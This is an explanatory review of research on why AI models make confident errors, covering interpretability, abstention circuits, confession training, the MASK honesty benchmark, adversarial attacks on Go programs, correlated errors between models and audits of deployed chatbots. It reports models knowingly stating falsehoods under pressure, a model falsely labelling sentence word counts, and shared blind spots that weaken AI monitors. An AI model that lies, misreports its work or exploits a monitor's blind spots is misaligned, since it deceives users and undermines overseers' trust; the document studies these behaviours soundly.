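Probes can show that information is present, but they don't explain why a model answers anyway. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. It broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and followed how some features strengthen or suppress others.

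Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features turned off the default and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppressed the default and the model declined to answer. They then artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin case, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

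The same mechanism can produce a natural hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently treated recognising the name as a sign that it knew the answer.

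In the Karpathy case, the model seems to have been completely unaware of its error. Lindsey and colleagues found no hidden signal that the title was wrong, only a mistaken signal of familiarity that weakened the model's doubt. This account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be very strong compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

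The "can't answer" signal also responds to things other than missing knowledge. According to a later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, telling the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature on a question it could answer. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" influenced the "unknown answer" feature, which suggests that perceived difficulty also affects whether the model declines.

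### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. Half of their questions were unanswerable because, for example, nobody knows the answer or a necessary document was missing. Before a model wrote anything, they calculated

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention.

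A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find which parts of the model decide whether it answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each component and trained the dials to improve that decision. They then pushed all the dials up in one run and down in another to see which ones resisted. In the typical model, about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

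Strengthening the abstention components cut false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models made the wrong decision on about 31% of them both before and after the change. These components therefore influence whether the models abstain, but strengthening them only made the models more cautious.

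Feeding the components' activity into a small classifier worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. Those figures imply that false answers fell to about 25%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. Still, the models contained information about whether to answer that their own decisions did not fully reflect.

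Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model that can detect when a passage lacks the necessary fact may still have no way to detect that it has learned a wrong date of birth.

### Training models to confess

Another way to get unreported information is to reward the model for reporting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. The confession is rewarded for honesty separately from the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward.

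In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement. It had evidently detected the problem earlier, because it had written in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact.

Across tests designed to provoke faults, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of faults it failed to confess is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those with no fault. That share would be 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

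Almost all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model did not realise it had made. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, add that the model confessed less often to faults caused by confusion than to intentional ones. A model can easily admit to deliberate cheating because it can point to what it did. They also warn that confessions may not reveal "unknown-unknowns", since a model might answer questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

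Confession training therefore works mainly on errors the model is aware of, and leaves most unknowing errors in place. It may catch a few of these, because the model looks at its work again when it writes a confession. A second look helped several of the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested.

Confession training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, unlike the reward that Damani and colleagues used for accurate confidence. Developers could therefore use it on work that nobody can grade, such as a safety assessment. But an honest confession would still include only the flaws that the model could recognise.

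### Saying something false and believing it

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates dishonesty from error by asking a model for the same fact in two ways. It first pressures the model to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement, and then asks about the fact neutrally several times to establish what the model believes. Suppose the US poverty rate in a given year was 11.4%. A model that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but 5% in the press statement has lied, while one that gives 9% both times is honest but wrong.

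Under this pressure, leading models from early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Most of these false statements were not unknowing errors. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answer matched their verdict 84% of the time.

Across 27 models, the ones trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The negative correlation with honesty is partly a result of the scoring. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently is counted as having "no belief", so it cannot be counted as lying, and larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. If a small model has beliefs about 50% of the facts and a large one about 90%, and each lies on 40% of those facts, the small model lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, though neither is more inclined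 to lie.

Ren and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are more disposed to dishonesty. It is better evidence that falsehoods can change from mistakes to knowing misstatements as models learn more. For example, a model can knowingly misstate the poverty rate only if it knows the rate. The tests deliberately pressured the models, so they don't show how often models contradict their beliefs when someone simply asks a question.

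### Does capability turn ignorance into unreported knowledge?

The same shift could happen without any pressure to lie. A more capable model may have internal signs of more of its errors and still give those wrong answers confidently. Suppose an old model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and has an internal sign of error on 5 of them, while a new model gets 12 wrong and has such a sign on 9. Unknowing errors fall from 15 to 3, but if neither model reports its doubts, the confident errors that users see fall only from 20 to 12.

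To support this hypothesis, researchers would need to collect the confident wrong answers of every model in one family and show that, at a fixed rate of false alarms, probes flag a larger share of them as model size increases. They would also have to rule out question difficulty as the explanation, perhaps by comparing models' hidden states as *Masked by Consensus* does. None of the studies discussed here makes that measurement. Yuan and colleagues come closest, with probes for six sizes of Qwen2.5.

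| Qwen2.5 model | Maths accuracy | Probe AUROC, cross-validated | Probe AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| 32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| 72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |

The signal doesn't grow steadily with size, and it was weakest in the two most accurate models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models eventually develop clearer representations of error. But the 72B model solved fewer problems than the 3B one, which is strange for a model of that size. Cut-off or badly formatted answers may account for many of its errors, and a probe would detect those easily. The cross-validated figures also rest on only 100 problems, and the 1.5B model's drop on new problems shows how misleading they can be.

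Other results weakly suggest that models' internal signals of error grow stronger with size. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the AUROC of probes rose from 0.80 to 0.84 between two sizes of GPT-2, and from 0.94 for Qwen2-7B to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers supplied the answers that these probes judged, so the results don't show whether the models recognised their own errors. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that a correctness probe was better calibrated in larger models. In most of the families that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model better separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that the internal signal for human-rated difficulty also grows with size, and more clearly than the signal for model-derived difficulty ratings. Better probe results in larger models could therefore come partly from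 a better sense of which questions people find hard.

A stronger internal signal may also show up in a model's written answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models to judge whether statements were supported. The written verdicts of a model with 0.6 billion parameters were no better than chance (0.50), although a probe scored 0.96. A model with 8 billion parameters was right in about 94% of the responses that contained a usable verdict, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained none. On this simple task, the smallest model left the most internal information unreported, and most of the larger model's failures were missing verdicts, which a user would notice.

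The familiar-name mechanism suggests that some errors models are unaware of could become more common in more capable models. A model trained on more text will recognise more names, including many it has little other information about. If recognition alone weakens its default refusal, it could start to answer questions that a model trained on less text would have declined, with no internal sign that its answers are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied only one model, so whether this happens as models improve is an open question.

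## Blind spots that persist: unusual inputs, adversaries and shared errors

If a model has no internal sign of an error, people can find it only by checking the model's output, and they mostly check the kinds of input they expect. A model's average accuracy could rise for years while it kept failing on inputs that its tests leave out. This is less likely if better accuracy on familiar data carries over to unfamiliar data.

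### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They tested each one on new data from the same source as its training data, and again on *shifted* data from a different source. For example, they trained some models to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on same-source data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis.

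For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Ordinary accuracy accounted for about 98% of the variation on the satellite images and over 99% on a newly collected copy of ImageNet, a standard image test. Old and new types of model lay on the same line, as did models with more or less training. This strongly supports the view that errors become rarer with capability, because whatever improved a model on familiar data also improved it on unfamiliar data.

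The line usually lay below the diagonal, which means that models did worse on shifted data. Its slope matters too. The axes use a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. In the simple theory that Miller and colleagues propose,

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ s × probit(ordinary accuracy),

where s depends on the shift. They illustrate it with s = 0.7. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy then gets about 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. Ordinary errors fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while errors on shifted data fall from 18.5% to 5.2%. The better model is better everywhere, but its error rate on unfamiliar data is now five times its ordinary error rate, compared with less than twice for the weaker model.

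Some shifts broke the pattern. In one test, models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of their training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from the new one. A hospital choosing between these models by their ordinary scores could not have known how accurate its choice would be on its own images. Adding a simple kind of random noise to images also weakened the relationship considerably.

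Later work suggests some causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the line relating the two accuracies bends into a crescent when the data contain misleading clues. The theory behind the straight line also assumes that nobody chooses the shift to target the models' weaknesses.

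### Language models and altered tasks

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that language models with better accuracy on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. But after controlling for accuracy on familiar data, the paper found that a model's success on one test of unfamiliar data did not reliably predict its success on another.

Newer models cope better with changes of wording and format. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on variations of a simple puzzle, and that those with 32 billion parameters beat far larger ordinary models. However, models that had learned to reason by imitating other models still did well on some versions of the puzzle and badly on others with the same solution. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reformatted competition maths problems in 13 ways. The accuracy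 of open models fell by up to 54% on average, while frontier models still solved most of the problems. Claude was an exception because it refused many of them, but a user can see a refusal.

*AgentPerturb*, by Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), contains the closest recent equivalent of the Miller plot for agents. They gave ten models 25 tasks from finance, consulting and law and 25 that involve several software tools. They altered one source of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of it false. The tasks could still be solved, though the model might have to ask the user for help.

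Every model did worse on both sets of tasks, losing on average 22% of its original score on the professional tasks and 26% on the software tasks. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. That favours the claim, but across all ten models the relationship between capability and score loss was weak and not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models whose general capability scores differed by one point lost 4% and 47% on the professional tasks. The individual figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

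Changes that caused no error message were particularly harmful. In a closer study of one model's tool use, Xu and colleagues found that a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran, so the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood the tool. They also read 30 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at tasks it had solved in their original form. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on unchecked. This model had the largest loss on the professional tasks, so stronger agents may well question such information more often.

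### The Go programs that could not see a ring

All these tests alter inputs without using information about a particular model's weaknesses. A deliberate search for those weaknesses can find much rarer failures. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go far better than any human.

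In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but fails to detect the danger, and loses the ring and the game.

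| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 positions per move. Looking further ahead helped, but at 10 million positions a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most games. (The last two figures come from only 50 games each.)

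KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could remain confident many moves after its position had become hopeless. The program uses this estimate to choose its moves, so the overconfidence affected its play as well as its reported chances. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of KataGo's network that reacted differently when the stones formed a ring. This shows that the network distinguished the shape, but not that it detected the danger.

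Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It beats KataGo only by exploiting this one mistake, so people far weaker than KataGo can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have since used the method to beat several leading Go programs.

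So a system with superhuman average skill can still make a gross, confident error that a novice could learn to avoid. The experiments do not show how often such an error would happen without an attacker. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had many enthusiast and professional users, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Dangerous rings are therefore probably rare in ordinary games. If KataGo lost one game in every 10,000 to such a ring, its average results would look almost perfect. That error rate would be good enough for a game, but might not be for a system that runs a power grid. Estimating the risk would require a large sample of ordinary operation, which a search for failures does not provide.

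### Three attempts at a repair

After the attack became known, KataGo's developers started about one in every 1,250 training games from ring positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94% of games, even without looking ahead. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

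Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was more of the same training for KataGo. A new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. KataGo's developer then added positions from that attack to the training, but another new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

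Next, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat nearly every attacker it had faced. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, and training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used for the defender. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether the usual design caused the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original ring attack also beat this program, which was just short of superhuman strength.

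Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, differing in size or in the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human. The programs had apparently learned to defend particular rings but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this happens because such programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which won't exploit a blind spot they share.

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because, they argue, defences able to withstand an attacker should also stop accidents. That may be true, but researchers looked for such a defence in Go, a narrow game with clear rules, and did not find one. But accidents do not adapt to a repair as a newly trained attacker does, so the training that cut the original attacker's wins to 6% might be adequate against rings that arise by chance, provided somebody has already discovered the problem.

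### Model size and resistance to manipulation

Size alone does not reliably protect language models against manipulated inputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. They then took examples the models had classified correctly and added text designed to make the models misclassify them.

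On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about one-fiftieth that size. Both tasks were easy enough that even small models did them well when not under attack, so accuracy in those conditions was little guide to these differences.

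Size helped more consistently when developers also trained models to resist attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it, though they used more computation, and they often coped better with types of attack they hadn't been trained on. Attackers kept the advantage at every size that Howe and colleagues studied, but the advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage.

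*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no such benefit in *reward models*, which score other models' answers during training. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than either the 1-billion or the 8-billion version, and one kind of manipulation worked more often on larger models. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had been trained to resist attacks.

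### When different models make the same mistake

The ring attack worked against programs from several developers, and language models may also share blind spots with one another. If they do, asking another model for a second opinion will help less than it seems to.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

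Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Stanford data predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

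similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81%. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.07 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.36. If each model were right on only 60% of questions, the same 88% agreement would give a similarity of about 0.80, because chance agreement would be only about 41%. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

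Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy on both tests they used. They also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and the graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

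The trend is open to doubt partly because better models get fewer easy questions wrong. Their remaining errors may come from questions that have one especially tempting wrong option or whose official answer is itself wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and might attract better models. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on agreement between models is still misled when both choose the same tempting wrong answer.

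### How much a second model helps

Suppose a main model and a second model answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each model gets 100 wrong. The user accepts an answer if the two agree and checks it otherwise. The table compares independent errors with two invented cases in which both models get 70 of the same questions wrong.

| | Main model's errors caught | Errors accepted | Right answers checked needlessly |
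|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 97 | 3 | 90 |
| 70 shared questions, same wrong answer on 60% | 58 | 42 | 30 |
| 70 shared questions, same wrong answer on 87% | 39 | 61 | 30 |

If the models' errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 10 questions and pick the same wrong option on about 3, so the second model catches nearly all of the first model's errors. If the errors mostly coincide, it misses about half. The number of errors the user accepts depends on both how often the models fail on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' headline figures cover only the second rate. If the models were both wrong on 10 questions and agreed on 60% of them, the user would accept only 6 errors.

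The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and is the average share of failing models that chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of the 15 models tested was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right only 75% of the time, would reach about 98% by voting. At least one model had the right answer on nearly every question, but voting could not identify which one.

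A second model can still be very useful on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families unanimously gave a wrong answer on only 6 of 198 hard science questions, and the grading was at fault in two of those. The other four were in chemistry and physics, and in one of them the models made the same mistaken assumption about how to set up the problem. The models were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems. The format of the maths problems probably helps, since two models that each slip in a calculation are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers to choose from.

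Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent models that a panel is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula then gives

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher still among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that comparison comes from other studies, and a surprising event will push almost any group's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

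Greater capability can therefore reduce errors and still weaken this kind of warning. For example, two older models might each be wrong on 20% of questions. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and the two give the same wrong answer on half of those, comparing their answers misses a quarter of each model's errors, or 5% of all its answers. Two newer models might each be wrong on 10% of questions, with the 70% overlap and 60% agreement from the table. The comparison then misses 42% of each model's errors, or 4.2% of all its answers. The error rate has halved, but the rate of missed errors has fallen by only about a sixth. The same problem would affect DeepMind's proposed monitor, an AI that reviews another AI's actions, if the two had similar blind spots. Choosing a monitor from another developer should help a little, but in Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer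 added only 2 to 7 percentage points to agreement on wrong answers.

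## Deployed systems and the people who check them

Comparing two models' answers will not catch mistakes that both make, and people still do much of the checking. Records of deployed systems give some evidence of how well people do this. But most of these records count failures and not successful uses, so a rising count may reflect only wider use or people looking harder for errors.

### Invented cases in court filings

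Lawyers who draft a filing with a language model sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings about this. He lists a case if a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and he makes a few exceptions for cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

The total has grown quickly. Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) put it at 116 in May 2025, and it had reached 712 when Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The later figures below come from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and from Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. The last column is calculated from the totals.

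| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew about twice as fast in 2026 as in the second half of 2025, though the pace has levelled off since June. This growth only roughly reflects when the courts ruled, because Charlotin may add older decisions as he finds them.

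Calculating the risk per filing would require the number of filings that lawyers and litigants write with AI, which is missing. Twenty of the first 116 cases came from the first 25 days of May 2025, or 0.8 a day. Five a day is about six times that rate. If the number of AI-drafted filings has also grown sixfold, each one is about as likely as before to end in such a ruling, and if it has grown more than that, the risk per filing has fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if nothing else had changed.

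The database is better evidence about checking. An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can look it up, so every entry involves a person who failed to make a simple check as well as a model that made something up. Willison had hoped that the first famous incident, in 2023, would warn other lawyers, but evidently not enough of them heeded it. Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. Such lawyers have fewer colleagues to read their drafts, but they may also account for a large share of the filings written with AI.

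Specialised tools that look up real sources do not remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These rates are for older tools and don't show how many of the errors a lawyer would have caught.

### News audits and the disappearing refusal

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating online. It records whether each response debunks the claim, repeats it or gives no answer. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. The share with no answer fell from 31% to zero.

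The table adds the July 2025 figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is the hallucination rate, calculated here as repeated claims divided by the sum of repeated claims and non-answers.

| NewsGuard audit | Debunked | Repeated the claim | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
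| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% |

Over a year, the chatbots gave more correct answers but also more false ones. NewsGuard (2025) notes in its press release that their failure rate, when non-answers count as failures, improved from 49% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a false answer does. If it does as much harm as a debunk does good, the net score (debunks minus false answers, weighted by harm) fell from 33 to 30. If it does half as much harm, the net score rose from 42 to 47.5.

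NewsGuard blames the change on web search. Chatbots used to decline questions about events after their training, but with search they began to answer them, sometimes using unreliable websites that propagandists had set up to influence their answers. This complicates Shah and colleagues' view that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information. Search gave the chatbots far more information, but some of it was false, and it filled the gap in their knowledge that had led them to decline.

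The rise in false answers is less certain than the fall in refusals. Between July and August 2025, the share of false claims that the systems repeated rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as over the whole year, so comparing two single months can mislead. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested only ten false claims, put the share at just over 28% in January 2026. Products also differed widely. Euronews (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude at 10% in August 2025, Google's Gemini at 17% and OpenAI's ChatGPT at 40%. Perplexity, a search-based assistant, had risen from 0% to 46% in a year.

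NewsGuard's audits test claims that are already fooling people, and nobody knows what share of ordinary questions resemble them. The audits also don't show what users would have read without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. Half of the questions were neutral ("did this happen?") and half took the falsehood for granted ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine was counted as leaving the story unchallenged if the only relevant links on its first page repeated it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots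 and the search engines.

So people who use a chatbot with a substantial error rate instead of a search engine may still come away with fewer falsehoods. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context. The second objection is partly fair, because NPR counted mixed responses as failures when it calculated how often the chatbots debunked a story.

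One of those mixed responses shows that a warning can be of little use when it comes late. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and described the supposed report. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. This error strictly counts as one that came with a warning, but a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed it.

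### Ordinary questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions that audiences had asked. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, such as a citation that did not support the claim, and 20% of responses had significant problems with accuracy.

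The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. Inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, but that could be chance, because the rounds had only 362 and 237 responses. Gemini's share of inaccurate responses fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, did not become more accurate. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants for the second round, which if anything should have made the later results worse.

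This is modest evidence that errors in use became rarer as products improved. But users also got fewer warnings, as the assistants' refusal rate fell from 3% of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the international one. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave explanations instead of simply admitting that nobody knew the answer.

Many of the errors came from out-of-date information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope. Copilot did so in a response that also gave the date of his death, so its error can't have been due only to a lack of information. Gemini denied that two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, although they had spent nine months there instead of the planned eight days. It suggested that the user was thinking of a film, which might have made a user who knew the truth doubt it.

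Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of responses about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. The prompts also included a request to use each broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't make. The journalists who marked the responses work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers. None of these audits tracked what people did with a wrong answer, so they measure exposure to errors rather than harm.

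### Why people check less as systems improve

A third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, according to BBC research cited by the EBU. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues also found that people who checked AI answers often marked wrong ones as correct.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

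The experiment predates today's assistants and covers one kind of work, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But it shows that lost attention can outweigh an improvement in the AI. People who stop checking altogether miss all of the better system's errors, which is worse than before only if those errors outnumber the ones they used to miss. Suppose a system makes 25 errors per 100 decisions and people catch half of them, missing 12.5. If the system improves to 15 errors and people stop checking, they miss all 15 and are worse off. If it improves to 5, they are better off even if they never check again.

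Checking less can be a reasonable response to a lower error rate. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds an error if there is one, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to fix. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves an average of 1.5 minutes, so it is worth doing. At 1%, it saves an average of 0.3 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes, so a sensible user stops checking.

This reasoning goes wrong when the user underestimates how much time an error can waste. If one error in a thousand wastes 100,000 minutes, the average time lost per error rises from 30 minutes to about 130, and checking is worthwhile again at an error rate of 1%. But a user would see about 100,000 outputs, on average, before meeting one of these errors, and most would have stopped checking long before then. An error can also waste other people's time, as when a lawyer cites an invented case and the judge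 and the other side look for it.

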